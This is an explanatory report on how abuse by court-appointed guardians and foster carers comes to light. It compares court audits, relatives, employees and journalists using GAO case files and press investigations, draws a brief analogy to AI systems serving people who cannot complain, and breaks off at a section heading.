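# How Abuse in Guardianship and Foster Care Is Detected, and What That Implies for AI Systems Serving People Who Cannot Complain

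## Guardians, foster care and the ways abuse can come to light

Guardianship and foster care are legal arrangements that put one person under another's care and control. In guardianship, a court appoints someone to make some or all decisions for an adult it finds unable to make them alone because of dementia, an intellectual disability, serious mental illness or a brain injury. In foster care, a child welfare agency takes a child out of an unsafe home and places the child with a foster family, with relatives, or in a group home or institution. Both arrangements exist to protect people, but some guardians and carers steal from, neglect or assault the people in their charge. Courts and agencies have a duty to check on these arrangements, but it is much less clear how often their checks find abuse, compared with how often relatives, banks or reporters do.

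### What guardians can do and what they must file

State law creates guardianship, and the terms vary by state. In the broad sense, a guardian is any person or agency that a court appoints to make decisions for an adult. A conservator is a guardian who controls the adult's money and property; some states call this a "guardian of the estate". The National Center on Elder Abuse's *Guardianship and Elder Mistreatment* uses "guardianship" for both, as does much of the literature. Older sources call the adult a "ward".

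A guardian may have authority to sell the home and belongings of the person under guardianship, sign contracts on their behalf and consent to all their medical treatment, according to *Environmental Scan of Guardianship Abuse and Fraud* (Teaster, Wood and colleagues, 2023), a review for the US Justice Department. A guardian may also charge fees and take them from the person's estate. Guardians can be relatives, paid professionals or agencies. All of them are fiduciaries, so the law requires them to act in the person's interest and avoid conflicts of interest.

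In return, the guardian reports to the court. *When the Guardian is An Abuser* (Pogach and Wood, 2019), a brief from the American Bar Association's Commission on Law and Aging, says that every state has statutes requiring financial accountings and reports on the person's condition, annually or at some other interval, unless the court directs otherwise. A conservator lists what the person owns in an inventory and then files accountings of income, spending and remaining assets. Many states also require a bond, a kind of insurance from which a court can recover stolen money. A guardian with personal powers reports on health and living arrangements, and some courts also want a care plan.

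Someone has to enforce these duties. Pogach and Wood describe the case of Mr. G, who was injured at birth and had a guardian for his whole adult life. A court had placed his settlement money in a trust. For 12 years the professional in charge of the trust made interest-free "loans" to himself, his friends and his business ventures, and never accounted to the court. Mr. G's lawyer discovered this by going through years of bank records.

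Part of the trouble is that guardianship doesn't suit the way courts work. Most cases end when the judge rules, but a guardianship begins with the ruling and may need the court's attention for decades. Teaster and colleagues add that some jurisdictions reward judges for closing cases quickly, and that all but 17 states send guardianship cases to courts of general jurisdiction, where they compete with felonies, divorces and traffic cases.

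Nobody knows exactly how many people are under guardianship. The National Center for State Courts, a research body for the state courts, estimated that there were 1.3 million open cases in 2016, with about $50 billion in assets under conservators' control. Its 2011 estimate, extrapolated from four states, was 1.5 million, with a plausible range from under 1 million to over 3 million. When Teaster and colleagues surveyed state court offices, respondents from at least 14 states could readily produce a count of their guardianship cases. Justice in Aging, an advocacy organisation, describes detailed data on guardianship as almost nonexistent.

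### How foster care places and supervises a child

In the United States, an agency normally needs a judge's order to remove a child, and after an emergency removal it must justify the removal to a judge within days. The court usually gives the agency legal custody, and the agency chooses the placement. All such placements are called out-of-home care, and abuse or neglect in them is called maltreatment in care. A foster parent manages the child's daily life but has less legal power than a guardian, because the agency, the court or sometimes the birth parents make the larger decisions, such as whether to consent to surgery.

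Supervision begins with licensing, which involves background checks and a home inspection. Federal law then calls for a caseworker to visit about once a month, mostly where the child lives, and for a court or panel to review the case at least every six months. Many children also have a lawyer or a trained volunteer to speak for them in court. Teaster and colleagues point out that the best-known volunteer program, Court-Appointed Special Advocates, has no counterpart for adults under guardianship. Under these rules, a foster child should see more officials than most adults with guardians do, but the child may not tell them anything.

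### Why the person harmed seldom complains

The most obvious reason is incapacity. A court appoints a guardian after finding that a person cannot manage certain decisions, and the same impairment may keep that person from noticing that the guardian is handling those decisions dishonestly. Someone with advanced dementia whose conservator receives the bank statements has almost no chance of noticing that $10,000 is missing.

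Many people understand that they are being abused and still keep quiet. Teaster and colleagues list shame, self-blame, fear of retaliation, and fear of losing their remaining independence as reasons. Victims may depend on the abuser for meals, medicine or a place to live, so a successful complaint could take away their only help. Some feel protective of the person who mistreats them. These findings come from research on vulnerable adults in general. So does the Justice Department estimate, cited by Teaster and colleagues, that only 1 in 24 cases of elder abuse is reported.

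A guardian can also cut the person off from other people. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Mistreatment and Abuse by Guardians and Other Fiduciaries* describes isolation as a tactic of abusive guardians, and notes that relatives may be able to go to court to enforce visiting rights where state law provides them. Isolation silences the person and removes the visitors who might have spoken up instead. Pogach and Wood list having no family or friends nearby and difficulty communicating basic needs among the risk factors for abuse.

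Guardianship also takes away legal rights, which can include the right to hire a lawyer or bring a lawsuit. Most state laws concentrate on a fair hearing before the appointment. According to AARP's *Adult Guardianship*, only a handful protect the person's rights afterwards. Few states have a formal procedure for complaints about guardians. The long-term care ombudsman, an official who takes up the complaints of nursing home residents, can look into a guardian's conduct, but only with the consent of the resident or "an appropriate representative". If the resident cannot consent, the investigation may depend on whether the guardian under suspicion counts as an appropriate representative. Pogach and Wood report, from anecdotes rather than data, that some adult protective services agencies, the state or local bodies that investigate abuse of vulnerable adults, do not pursue a case if a guardian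 is already in place, apparently because they treat the appointment as the solution.

Finally, people who do speak may not be believed. In interviews for the cohort study *Why do prospective and retrospective measures of childhood maltreatment differ?*, seven participants said that as children they had told an adult about maltreatment and the adult had not believed them. One had told his stepfather, his grandmother and a teacher. That study concerned children generally, but a foster child has the further disadvantage of accusing someone the state has vetted. *Stigma, epistemic injustice, and "looked after children"*, a British paper, discusses a review of sexual abuse in Hackney, London, where one abuser remained an approved foster carer for almost two decades. The young people told no one until many years later, and some then told trusted friends rather than professionals. The police had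 received an earlier allegation, but they filed it as intelligence and did not investigate.

A witness at a US Senate hearing in 2003 asked how anyone could count the victims of guardianship when such people "have no way of speaking up, making themselves and their plight visible".

### Inspection and complaint

Political scientists have a standard way of describing the choice a court or agency faces here. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, tried to explain why the US Congress seemed to put so little effort into watching the agencies it had created. They argued that Congress had two methods of oversight and that critics were looking for only one.

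Congress's visible method of overseeing agencies is the "police patrol". The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) quotes a definition in which Congress examines a sample of an agency's activities without waiting for a complaint, aiming to find and correct violations and discourage others. Annual budget hearings are an example. The other method is the "fire alarm", in which Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and organised groups examine what an agency does, accuse it of violations and seek a remedy. Congress then waits for someone to report a problem. In 2014, for instance, it opened broad investigations of the veterans' health service after news organisations and an inspector general had reported long waiting lists and the deaths of veterans on them.

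Alarms are attractive because they leave the monitoring to somebody else. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) describes a fire alarm as a reliable notice of bad performance that reaches the boss free or nearly free. Agencies that expect an alarm may also behave better in advance. McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that legislators would prefer alarms to patrols and that this preference did not mean they were neglecting their duty.

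That conclusion depends on who can pull the alarm. *Introduction to the American Political Process* (Magazinnik, 2020), a set of lecture slides from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, lists the supports the method needs: access to information, standing to challenge decisions in court, and help in acting together. Trade associations and environmental groups have all three, but a person under guardianship tends to have none. Some states seal guardianship files to everyone except the parties, the appointment may have removed the person's standing, and people under guardianship can rarely find one another.

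So somebody else, such as a relative, a nurse or a bank clerk, has to raise the alarm. This is third-party detection, meaning discovery by someone who is neither the carer nor the person in care. It can work well. In another of Pogach and Wood's cases, an 87-year-old woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease had lost $100,000 to her nephew and land, jewellery and shares to her daughter. Both had been her guardians. She was lucky to have a son who noticed. He told the court what he suspected, and a lawyer recovered much of what she had lost.

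Third parties also have interests of their own. Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, observes that fire alarms are by definition people whom the decisions affect, so an overseer cannot simply take their word. Cameron and Gordon give the example of students, who complain about grades that are too low but never about grades that are too high. A relative who hopes to inherit has a strong reason to watch a conservator's spending, including spending that makes the old person comfortable, and perhaps a weaker reason to notice loneliness or bedsores. Overseers also learn to ignore complaints when there are too many. A judge who has sat through years of family quarrels may discount the next accusation, which would be a mistake in at least some cases, because Pogach and Wood list a contested appointment as a risk factor for abuse.

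Inspection does not require a complainant, but it takes more work. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, identify three ways for an overseer to learn what an agent is doing: watch directly, read the agent's own report, or listen to an informed third party. Watching directly uses up some of the time and effort that delegation was meant to save. Reading the agent's report is easier, but the agent may leave out anything embarrassing.

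This matters for courts because an accounting is the conservator's own report. A court clerk who checks every year that the accounting has arrived and looks complete is on patrol in the sense that nobody had to complain, but sees only what the conservator chose to write down. An auditor who compares the accounting with bank statements is testing whether it is accurate, though both activities are often called monitoring.

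Teaster and colleagues found four main routes by which states learn of possible abuse by guardians, all of them limited in practice. Guardians may not file their reports and accountings, and courts may not fully review the ones they receive. Responses to complaints vary widely. Adult protective services pass allegations on to the court in only some states. Visitor programmes, which send someone to see how the person is doing, exist in a few states and a number of localities. Only the court's own review of the reports and the visitor programmes can begin without somebody raising a concern.

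### Share of discoveries and detection rate

A detection channel is the route by which abuse first became known to someone able to act. There are two ways to measure how much a channel contributes, and people often confuse them:

- share of discoveries = cases the channel found ÷ all cases that anyone found
- detection rate = cases the channel found ÷ all cases that exist

An invented example shows how much they can differ. Suppose a court oversees 1,000 people under guardianship, and guardians are exploiting 50 of them. Forty of the 50 have attentive relatives and 10 have nobody. Relatives notice a quarter of the 40 cases, or 10. The court audits a random 5% of its files. Those 50 files contain 2.5 cases of exploitation on average, and an audit detects exploitation 60% of the time when it is present, so the audits find an average of 1.5 cases.

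| | Relatives | Audits of 5% of files | Audits of every file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found among the 40 people with relatives | 10 | 1.2 | 24 |
| Found among the 10 people without | 0 | 0.3 | 6 |
| Found in all | 10 | 1.5 | 30 |
| Detection rate across all 50 | 20% | 3% | 60% |

Relatives exposed about nine in ten of this court's known cases, but they missed 30 of the 40 cases they could have seen. Abuse of the 10 people without relatives went almost entirely undetected. The audits found little because the court did so few. Had it audited every file, it would have found about 30 of the 50 cases, including 6 of the 10 involving people with no one to speak for them. A researcher who looked only at the known cases would miss this, and might well conclude that families protect people and audits are useless.

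The relatives' share would also drop, even if they were just as watchful. If they noticed the same 10 cases and the full audits found another 24, relatives would account for about three in ten discoveries. A group's share of discoveries therefore depends on how hard everyone else is looking.

The example overstates the value of audits in some respects. Auditing every file means twenty times the work, the 60% is an assumption, and bank statements do not show physical abuse. The example also assumes the figure of 50, which real courts do not have. None of the state experts whom Teaster and colleagues interviewed could collect information on how common confirmed abuse by guardians is, and very little data exist even on how many complaints arrive. In a 2014 survey for a federal advisory body, two-thirds of respondents said that their court had acted against at least one guardian for misconduct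 or serious failure in the previous three years. This shows that courts sometimes act, but not how many cases they missed.

### The claim and the evidence for it

Many people believe that relatives, whistleblowers, journalists and banks find most of the abuse that comes to light, and that courts find little. They may be right about the shares, but it does not follow, as people tend to conclude, that official checks cannot find abuse and that the sensible course is to make complaining easier. The invented court shows why. A young child or an adult with dementia who relies on an AI system may be no better able to report its failures than a guardian's, so anyone who plans to depend on complaints there has reason to ask how well complaints have served people in care.

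Case files and newspaper investigations start from abuse that has already been discovered, so they can show shares of known cases but almost nothing about rates. Media exposés also tend to focus on sensational family disputes, as Teaster and colleagues found. Reports from banks and adult protective services are more numerous, but many record unconfirmed suspicions. Audits come closer to measuring a detection rate when auditors choose files without waiting for a tip. Surveying children directly and matching different agencies' records by computer can uncover abuse that no one reported. Research on fraud, most of it about companies, offers methods for estimating how much stays hidden, although companies have shareholders and employees who can complain for themselves.

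## Case files: how known guardianship abuse was discovered

The simplest way to learn who discovers abuse by guardians is to read about guardians who were caught. The National Center for State Courts and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, have each published a set of such cases. Neither was mainly studying who first noticed the abuse, so many of the accounts omit this information, and the others mention it only in passing, in half a sentence about a tip or an audit.

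### Twenty closed cases

The most detailed set of case files is in GAO's *Guardianships* (2010). A Senate committee wanted to know whether allegations of abuse by guardians were widespread. GAO gathered hundreds of allegations from 45 states and the District of Columbia, but could not answer the question because it found nobody who kept the necessary counts. It instead examined 20 closed cases in which a court or disciplinary body had found a guardian guilty or liable within the previous 15 years. To find them, its investigators searched legal databases and asked state investigators, lawyers and advocacy groups for leads. They favoured cases involving professional guardians, agencies with many clients, or relatives who had done especially serious harm.

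The guardians in these cases stole or improperly obtained $5.4 million from 158 people. GAO judged that courts failed to screen the guardian adequately in 6 of the 20 cases and failed to oversee the guardian after appointment in 12. Some courts did not follow up irregularities in accountings, and some did not penalise guardians who filed nothing. In Colorado, a conservator submitted no interim financial reports for three years. The court's examiners told the family they lacked both the time and the knowledge to handle the case.

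After reading that, one would expect courts to have discovered almost none of the abuse. GAO did not sort its cases by detection channel, but its descriptions are full enough for a rough sort:

| How the abuse came to light | Cases | Where |
|---|---|---|
| The court, or someone it appointed | 6 | Alaska, Arizona, New Hampshire, New York, Washington (2) |
| Outsiders, or an unnamed person's tip | 2 | Kansas, Missouri |
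| The guardian or the guardian's staff | 2 | Alabama, District of Columbia |
| Relatives (implied) | 1 | Colorado |
| Not stated | 9 | Arizona, California, Connecticut, Iowa, New York, North Carolina, Oklahoma (2), Texas |

Courts account for 6 of the 11 cases in which GAO gives any indication of how the abuse was discovered. But several of those six are weak examples of detection by courts, and the two cases that outsiders or a tip exposed were among the worst in the set.

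In Kansas, a licensed social worker and his wife, a nurse, ran an unlicensed group home for adults with severe mental illness. The husband was also the guardian and conservator of one resident, a 50-year-old woman, and the couple received Social Security benefits on behalf of six residents. For almost two decades they forced residents to perform sexual acts, which they billed to Medicare as therapy. They took nearly $250,000 from the woman. The husband was her landlord, therapist and guardian, roles in which separate people might otherwise have checked on one another. One resident testified that he enforced a code of silence. A federal court later found that he had never filed the accountings he owed to the state court.

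The abuse at the home was discovered because children on a school bus saw residents working naked on the couple's farm. Local authorities and federal health investigators opened an inquiry, and a federal court eventually sentenced the husband to 30 years in prison and the wife to 15. The judge was convinced that the home would still have been in business "but for the sighting by the children on the school bus". He was probably right. A clerk tracking overdue accountings could have noticed that this guardian's were missing, but even from a complete set the court would have learned nothing about what was happening to the residents.

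The guardian in the Missouri case was a taxi driver with convictions for armed robbery and other crimes. He got to know a retired antiques dealer with Alzheimer's disease by driving him to restaurants and the bank. After the man fell and went into a nursing home, the driver presented himself to the managers as the man's caretaker. With the help of lawyers, the driver became the man's guardian, conservator and beneficiary, and co-trustee of his assets with a bank. In 2004 he moved the man into his own house.

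About a year later, a Kansas City detective received a tip that someone was exploiting the antiques dealer. She and other officers went to the house and found him bedridden in the basement, wearing a diaper and an old knit shirt, with no telephone or water. A surveillance camera was his only link to the rest of the house. He was extremely dehydrated, and he died of natural causes at 87, 12 days after leaving the basement. The driver had embezzled more than $640,000 and spent some of it on a Hummer.

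GAO does not identify the person who gave the tip, who might have been a friend, a nurse or someone at the bank. Its summary credits county workers with the rescue, but its longer narrative credits the police. Officials told GAO that no probate hearing was held because the man appeared to consent to the changes. If so, a court may have had little chance to detect anything.

### What the courts found

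The best example of a court discovering abuse comes from Alaska. A veteran with schizophrenia inherited $90,000 in 1992, and a court appointed a private company as his conservator. In December 1996 the court ordered a visitor, an outsider who looks into a case for the judge, to report on how the company had handled his money. She found that it had bought mental health services for him at a price 1,500 percent higher than necessary. It had also made improper travel charges and billed for several employees doing the same job. In GAO's account, she found this without anyone accusing the company of theft, though GAO does not explain why the court sent her.

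The inheritance had run out by 1995, at least a year before the visitor began. The company went bankrupt in 2002, and the bankruptcy trustee estimated that its officers had stolen or mismanaged $454,416 belonging to other clients. Most of this happened between about 1998 and 2002, after the visitor had reported on the veteran's case, so discovering one client's losses did not protect the rest. At least 78 of the victims in GAO's set, nearly half the total, were therefore clients of an Alaska company that a court already had reason to distrust.

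The two Washington cases concern neglected duties more than theft. In one, a court-appointed lawyer found that a professional guardian had not visited a man for eight months and was nine months late with his care plan and inventory. The guardian received disciplinary letters and continued to serve 86 adults. In the other, a court-appointed investigator found that an agency had failed to report the deaths of seven people under guardianship, in one case for two years. The agency caught up on its paperwork and continued operating.

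In two cases, one in New Hampshire and one in New York, the guardian's own request drew the court's attention. A New Hampshire man asked for permission to move his father to American Samoa and borrow $90,000 from him, partly to start a business. The court refused, removed him as guardian and ordered a final accounting. He fled the country with thousands of dollars of his father's money. In New York, a lawyer who had already taken nearly $74,000 in excessive fees from a 92-year-old woman asked for another $27,000 when he tried to end the guardianship. The judge refused, saying that the lawyer had "collected nearly every conceivable fee". The same court had appointed him even though the woman's doctor had found her vulnerable to financial exploitation.

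In Arizona, a niece took more than $200,000 from her aunt and used it for loans and gifts to her children. Her lawyer had listed the transactions in two annual accountings. GAO writes that the court discovered the misappropriation "in the end", but doesn't say whether somebody read the accountings or complained.

None of the six cases is a clear example of routine court review catching a thief. A North Carolina case suggests why such examples might be rare. The guardian, a former president of the county bar association, certified that a veteran's bank balance was $356,142 when the account held $21,792. A statement obtained directly from the bank would have exposed him, but courts do not request one in a routine review.

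Apart from the missed visits in Washington, the problems that the courts and their appointees found in these six cases all appear in financial records and filings. In Kansas and Missouri, the most serious harm was physical, and it stopped because someone saw it or told the police. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but one would make sense, since a judge usually sees the guardian's papers and rarely sees where the person under guardianship lives.

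### Cases from the press and from public records

Who appears to have discovered the abuse depends on how the cases were collected. *Examples of Conservator Exploitation*, a 2018 brief from the National Center for State Courts, draws on a search of national online media for reports of exploitation by conservators between July 2015 and December 2016. The search identified 27 cases, and the brief adds some older ones as illustrations. It describes nine individual cases and does not credit a court with discovering any of them.

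Newspapers exposed two of the brief's cases, in Columbus, Ohio, and Palm Beach County, Florida. In a third, the conservator of Thelma Gums, a California woman with various medical problems, was her daughter. Other relatives discovered that the daughter had signed Gums's house over to herself, and they petitioned the court, which removed the daughter as conservator and returned the house. In Oregon, the family also objected to the conservator's conduct, but with much less success. The brief does not explain how the abuse was discovered in its Nevada and Virginia cases.

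Public officials started the remaining three, but none of those officials supervised guardians for a court. In Nebraska in 2013, state auditors were examining a benefits programme for people who were elderly, blind or disabled. They noticed that Judith Widener, a court-appointed conservator who ran a guardianship company, had not filed annual reports on her clients' accounts and condition. They told the county attorney, who suspended her company's bank accounts and discovered that she had stolen more than $25,000. The audit uncovered the problem without a complaint. It also reflects slightly badly on the courts, because routine court review is supposed to catch unfiled reports.

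In Texas, a nursing home ombudswoman complained to the state's guardianship certification board about Eric Watts, a professional conservator who had stopped visiting a woman and stopped paying her nursing home bills. The board put him on probation and ordered him to pay $17,500 in overdue bills. When he eventually lost his licence, all his cases passed to his wife, also a professional conservator. Relatives soon complained that she was withholding money and not visiting. They and adult protective services tried to take their complaints to the county judge, but nothing happened. The licensing authorities eventually fined her $25,500, or $500 for each of 51 clients.

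In the Minnesota case, Stephan Grisham, the president of a guardianship company, began stealing from clients as early as 2012 to pay for his gambling. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which supervises people who receive benefits on veterans' behalf, started investigating him in 2013 over his handling of one veteran's money. The company's lawyers and employees then confronted him with evidence of wrongdoing and turned him in to the police. He confessed to stealing $120,000.

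The same department had done much less in the North Carolina case. It twice suspended payments to the guardian because he had not filed his accountings, and reinstated him once he submitted them. It never told the local court, and the thefts went on for 14 years. A federal agency that pays benefits has its own reason to examine a guardian's records, but it may accept them without examining them.

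Six years after its 2010 study, GAO summarised eight more closed cases in *Elder Abuse* (Larin, 2016), its testimony to the Senate. Investigators had found seven of them by searching public records. All eight involved financial exploitation. Only one summary shows who noticed first. In that case, a professional guardian in Virginia discovered that his legal assistant was stealing from an elderly person's accounts to support a drug habit. Because he had a personal relationship with her, he left her access in place and tried to hide the extent of the thefts, which totalled more than $100,000, from the police.

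The Texas guardian in Larin's testimony seems to be Watts's wife. Both accounts describe more than 50 clients, months without contact, facilities waiting for payment, and a fine of over $25,000. Relatives and adult protective services had been complaining for some time, but anyone who had only the testimony would have to file the case under "not stated". When a summary doesn't mention a complainant, it is often only because the writer had no reason to include one.

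### Employees who knew

A dishonest guardian's employees may be best placed to notice, because they see the bank statements. In the District of Columbia, a lawyer serving as guardian let her secretary write cheques on her clients' accounts. The secretary forged the lawyer's signature, took nearly $50,000 from two women and disappeared. The secretaries who replaced her reported problems with an account, but the lawyer decided they were all incompetent and fired them one after another. One of the two women had died by the time the court discovered the theft from her. GAO does not explain how the court found out.

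The largest case with documented employee involvement is that of Ayudando Guardians, a firm in Albuquerque, New Mexico. It acted as guardian or conservator for some clients and as representative payee for others, receiving their federal benefits for them. The U.S. Department of Justice announced charges against the firm and its two founders in July 2017. The SSA Office of the Inspector General (2025), which investigates fraud involving Social Security, reports that the firm's president was sentenced to 47 years. Over more than a decade, she and three others had embezzled over $11 million from nearly 1,000 people and spent it on things like Caribbean cruises and expensive houses.

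Several employees exposed the scheme by going to the FBI after they noticed irregularities in the firm's operations and clients' accounts, according to the Albuquerque Journal's *Ayudando Guardians victims get $4.9 million*. But according to a prosecutors' memorandum cited by the newspaper, an accountant for the firm had realised five years earlier that its owners were using it as "a family ATM". He signed an agreement with the firm's lawyer and did not alert the authorities.

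Employees made this discovery, but an employee's silence helps to explain why it took so long. Counting only the final tip therefore overstates how reliably employees expose abuse. Case files don't show how many bookkeepers and secretaries at other firms have seen something similar and never reported it. Some employees also take part in the abuse. In GAO's California case, a temporary worker in a county guardian's office cashed $90,000 of clients' cheques and testified that a colleague with 22 years' service had taught her how and split the money with her. The office served people who had no relatives willing or able to look after them. No one audited the accounts of its hundreds of other clients, so there may have been more victims than the 20 known.

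### Relatives, and what it costs them

Relatives appear as the discoverers less often than one might expect, with one implied case in GAO's 2010 set, two among the nine press cases and none in Larin's testimony. They may have discovered some of the cases with no stated discoverer. A relative who suspects abuse might also fail to prove it.

Benjamin Alfano, an Air Force veteran and former FBI agent in Oregon, had multiple sclerosis. His family noticed people trying to exploit him in his assisted living home and asked the court to make his eldest son his guardian. The court appointed a professional conservator instead. According to the National Center for State Courts, the conservator moved Alfano in the middle of the night to a home far from his family, isolated him further and drained his funds. Alfano's youngest daughter spent everything she had trying to have the conservator replaced, but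 failed. Alfano died in 2011, and prosecutors never charged the conservator with a crime.

The daughter was at a disadvantage that seems to be common. For their 2018 brief, the National Center for State Courts and its partners interviewed nine reporters and five relatives of victims. They found that families paid for lawsuits with their own money, and that the estate was usually empty by the time they sued. The conservator paid for the defence out of the victim's money. A conservator could also use the estate's money to stir up quarrels among the relatives, which made the complaint look like another family feud. Fourteen interviews about cases that had already reached the newspapers can't show how often this happens, but the incentive exists wherever a court lets a conservator charge legal costs to the estate.

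In most of these cases the discovery came too late to recover much. Four of the guardians in GAO's 2010 set, in Colorado, Missouri, New York and North Carolina, together owed more than $4 million in court-ordered repayments. When GAO checked that year, they had paid less than $7,500 in total. Victims in five other cases did better because a bonding or insurance company covered most or all of the loss. Insurance also helped Ayudando's clients. The government raised only $138,767 from the owners' forfeited assets, then sued the firm's insurer and settled for $4.9 million. The firm had that policy because the Social Security Administration required it.

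A current California court case shows what can make a relative's complaint succeed. State prosecutors accuse Gregory Oveross, a licensed professional conservator in the Los Angeles area, of stealing more than $6 million from clients with the help of his accountant. Both have pleaded not guilty. *The state says he stole millions from California seniors*, an August 2026 investigation by the California news organisation CalMatters, traces how the allegations emerged.

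One of Oveross's clients was Jean Elbert, who had dementia. Her extended family lived far away, and her closest relative, her brother, had Alzheimer's disease. Prosecutors say that over about a year Oveross wrote himself 19 cheques totalling $670,000 from her accounts and left them out of his report to the court. The state's form has a column for the cheque number of every expense. Oveross left the whole column blank, and a judge approved the report anyway.

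Elbert died in 2019. Her brother was due to inherit $764,000, and when the money did not arrive, his son sued. The son's lawyer discovered that money was missing from the conservatorship. In 2023 the son and one of Oveross's clients complained to the state bureau that licenses professional fiduciaries, and its investigator passed the matter to the California Department of Justice. Oveross kept a valid licence for more than two years after that.

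The nephew had a specific sum to look for, a legal claim to it on his father's behalf, and a lawyer. Many relatives seem to lack these advantages, and he got them only after his aunt died. If she had lived another ten years, or died poor, it isn't obvious that anyone would have gone through her accounts. A client was also involved, which is one of the few signs in these files of a complaint by someone the guardian was serving. CalMatters does not describe that client, who may not have been under guardianship.

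### What the files leave out

The California Attorney General's Office's announcement of the same case, *Attorney General Bonta Announces the Arrest of Los Angeles Area Licensed Fiduciary* (2026), does not mention the nephew. It credits a "comprehensive forensic accounting investigation" of five clients' accounts. The accountants did establish the scale of the alleged thefts, including thefts from people whose heirs had not exposed them. But a researcher who had only the announcement would record this as a case that state investigators discovered.

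Other official records don't explain how the abuse was discovered. In August 2026 a federal jury convicted Linda Laird, who had been her grandmother's co-guardian and co-conservator in Washington, DC. While the grandmother lived in a nursing home, Laird and her father had taken more than $21,000 in Social Security benefits and over $100,000 from the grandmother's bank accounts. The D.C. Office of the Inspector General's *Maryland Woman Found Guilty of Financial Exploitation of an Elderly Incapacitated Victim* (2026) lists three offices that investigated and two prosecutors, but not what prompted the investigation. It might have started with an unpaid nursing home bill, a bank, a relative or a computer check.

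Of the 37 case descriptions in GAO's two sets and the nine press cases, 18 omit who discovered the abuse. That is enough to overturn any ranking of discoverers. If relatives discovered most of those 18, relatives would be far ahead of the courts, and if audits did, the usual account of official checks would be wrong. No bank is named as the discoverer in any of the 37, but banks' reports of suspected crime are confidential, so a bank could have started several of these cases without GAO or a newspaper learning of it.

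How researchers choose cases also affects who seems to have discovered them. GAO looked for formal findings of guilt or liability, largely in court and disciplinary records, and found that courts had discovered the most cases. The National Center searched the news and found cases discovered by newspapers, relatives and outside agencies. Neither result is much evidence about guardianship in general, and both organisations warn readers not to generalise from their cases. Press reports also tend to focus on professionals. In the National Center's search, 18 of the 26 conservators were not related to the victim. The researchers suspected that reporters prefer such cases because they involve more victims and larger sums.

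A search limited to convictions would have missed 24 of the National Center's 27 press cases. The media had reported criminal charges in nine of the 27 and convictions in three. In 2010, GAO also included civil and administrative findings, but it would still have missed the Oregon conservator. Sealed records hide other cases. According to the National Center for State Courts' *Detecting Exploitation by Conservators* (2018), 13 states have laws that generally seal entire guardianship records, sometimes only after a judge finds that the original petition was malicious. Abuse that nobody discovered has no case file, which might have been true of the Kansas group home if a school bus had not passed it.

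That second brief is about third parties, and it begins from the position that courts cannot fully detect exploitation by themselves and need a broader set of "eyes and ears". This is plausible, and the cases from Kansas, Texas and Albuquerque support it. But the authors had very little data on how much those eyes and ears pick up. The phrase "not known" occurs seven times in six pages. Four of the seven concern the central question:

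- how far relatives and others entitled to see a conservator's accountings actually read them and report what they find
- how often adult protective services encounter exploitation by conservators and report it
- how often long-term care ombudsmen do so
- whether the police pursue complaints about conservators, pass them to the court, or drop them because a court is already supervising the case

The other three concern privacy rules and judges' training. According to the brief, nobody has collected information on exploitation complaints against lawyers who serve as conservators, and Minnesota, which audits accounts professionally, is the only state with an empirical study of how much exploitation there is.

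The brief contains few figures, but it reports that the Center for Guardianship Certification, which runs a voluntary national certification programme, received eight complaints in 2017 about the 1,301 guardians it had certified. Earlier years were similar. From 2008 to 2017 the Center referred 23 complaints to a review board, which imposed sanctions in 15 cases and revoked eight certificates for offences such as embezzlement. Complaints may be rare because guardians who volunteer for certification are unusually honest. But about two-thirds of the referred complaints ended in sanctions, so it seems at least as likely that people complain only when the evidence is already overwhelming, and that many of the people these guardians serve do not know the Center exists.

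## Newspaper investigations of guardianship courts

Judges see guardianships one case at a time and seldom compare one guardian's cases. Reporters can compare files from many judges. Several American news organisations have done so since 1987, and their work has prompted most of the best-known reforms. Reporters sometimes discovered abuse or poor supervision that nobody had noticed, but more often they publicised what a relative, an employee or an official had already reported without much effect.

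### Reading files by the thousand

The oldest and broadest of these investigations is the Associated Press's *Guardianship* (1987). Reporters in every state spent a year on it and examined more than 2,200 randomly chosen court files. Accountings were missing or incomplete in 48% of the files, and 13% contained nothing later than the order that created the guardianship. Only 16% contained reports on the person's health and well-being.

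Because the files were chosen at random, these percentages can be used to estimate how common the findings are across guardianship cases, unlike counts based on known scandals. With a simple random sample of that size, the 48% would be accurate to within about two percentage points. The real margin is wider because the files came from particular courthouses.

The Associated Press, though, measured missing paperwork. In Ada County, Idaho, a reporter and a clerk pulled 12 files that contained only the original order. The clerk worked out that all 12 people had died and that nobody had closed their cases. Some of those guardians may have stolen money, but a file with no accountings doesn't show whether they did. The accountings that did exist were sometimes more revealing. Judges had approved payments to car dealers for people who were not allowed to drive, and more than 4% of the files included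 gifts that guardians had made from the person's money.

In the individual cases of abuse, someone outside the court had usually noticed first. A lawyer misused $25,000 in Social Security cheques over a decade, and a Pittsburgh court found out only when a state hospital complained about unpaid bills. In San Diego, judges routinely approved the accountings of a lawyer who was stealing hundreds of thousands of dollars from his client. A friend became suspicious after the client died.

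California also supplied the main evidence in favour of official checks. It was the only state that paid court investigators to visit people under guardianship periodically. The Associated Press reported that these investigators had caught conservators starting businesses with their clients' money and, in some cases, physically abusing the clients. The Associated Press did not count these cases, but they show that a court can discover both kinds of abuse by sending investigators to visit.

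The series led to congressional hearings, a national conference and legislation, according to the journalist Yeoman. Problems persisted in California. In 2005 the Los Angeles Times published a four-part series based on more than 2,400 cases that the state's professional conservators had handled since 1997. IRE's *Calif. conservators profit from vulnerable seniors*, a summary from an association of investigative journalists, reports that courts had placed more than 500 older people with for-profit conservators without their consent, at hearings that lasted minutes. Each judge could have known this about his or her own hearings, but the total emerged only when reporters added up the cases.

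A background paper by the California Assembly Judiciary Committee repeats the newspaper's estimate that about 500 professionals controlled $1.5 billion belonging to at least 4,600 adults. It quotes a judge who admitted that, given the number of cases before him, he "probably missed some things". The series prompted a task force of the state's judicial council and a bill to license and audit professional conservators, described in the Los Angeles Times' *Elder Care Reforms OKd*.

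### Columbus: one lawyer with 400 clients

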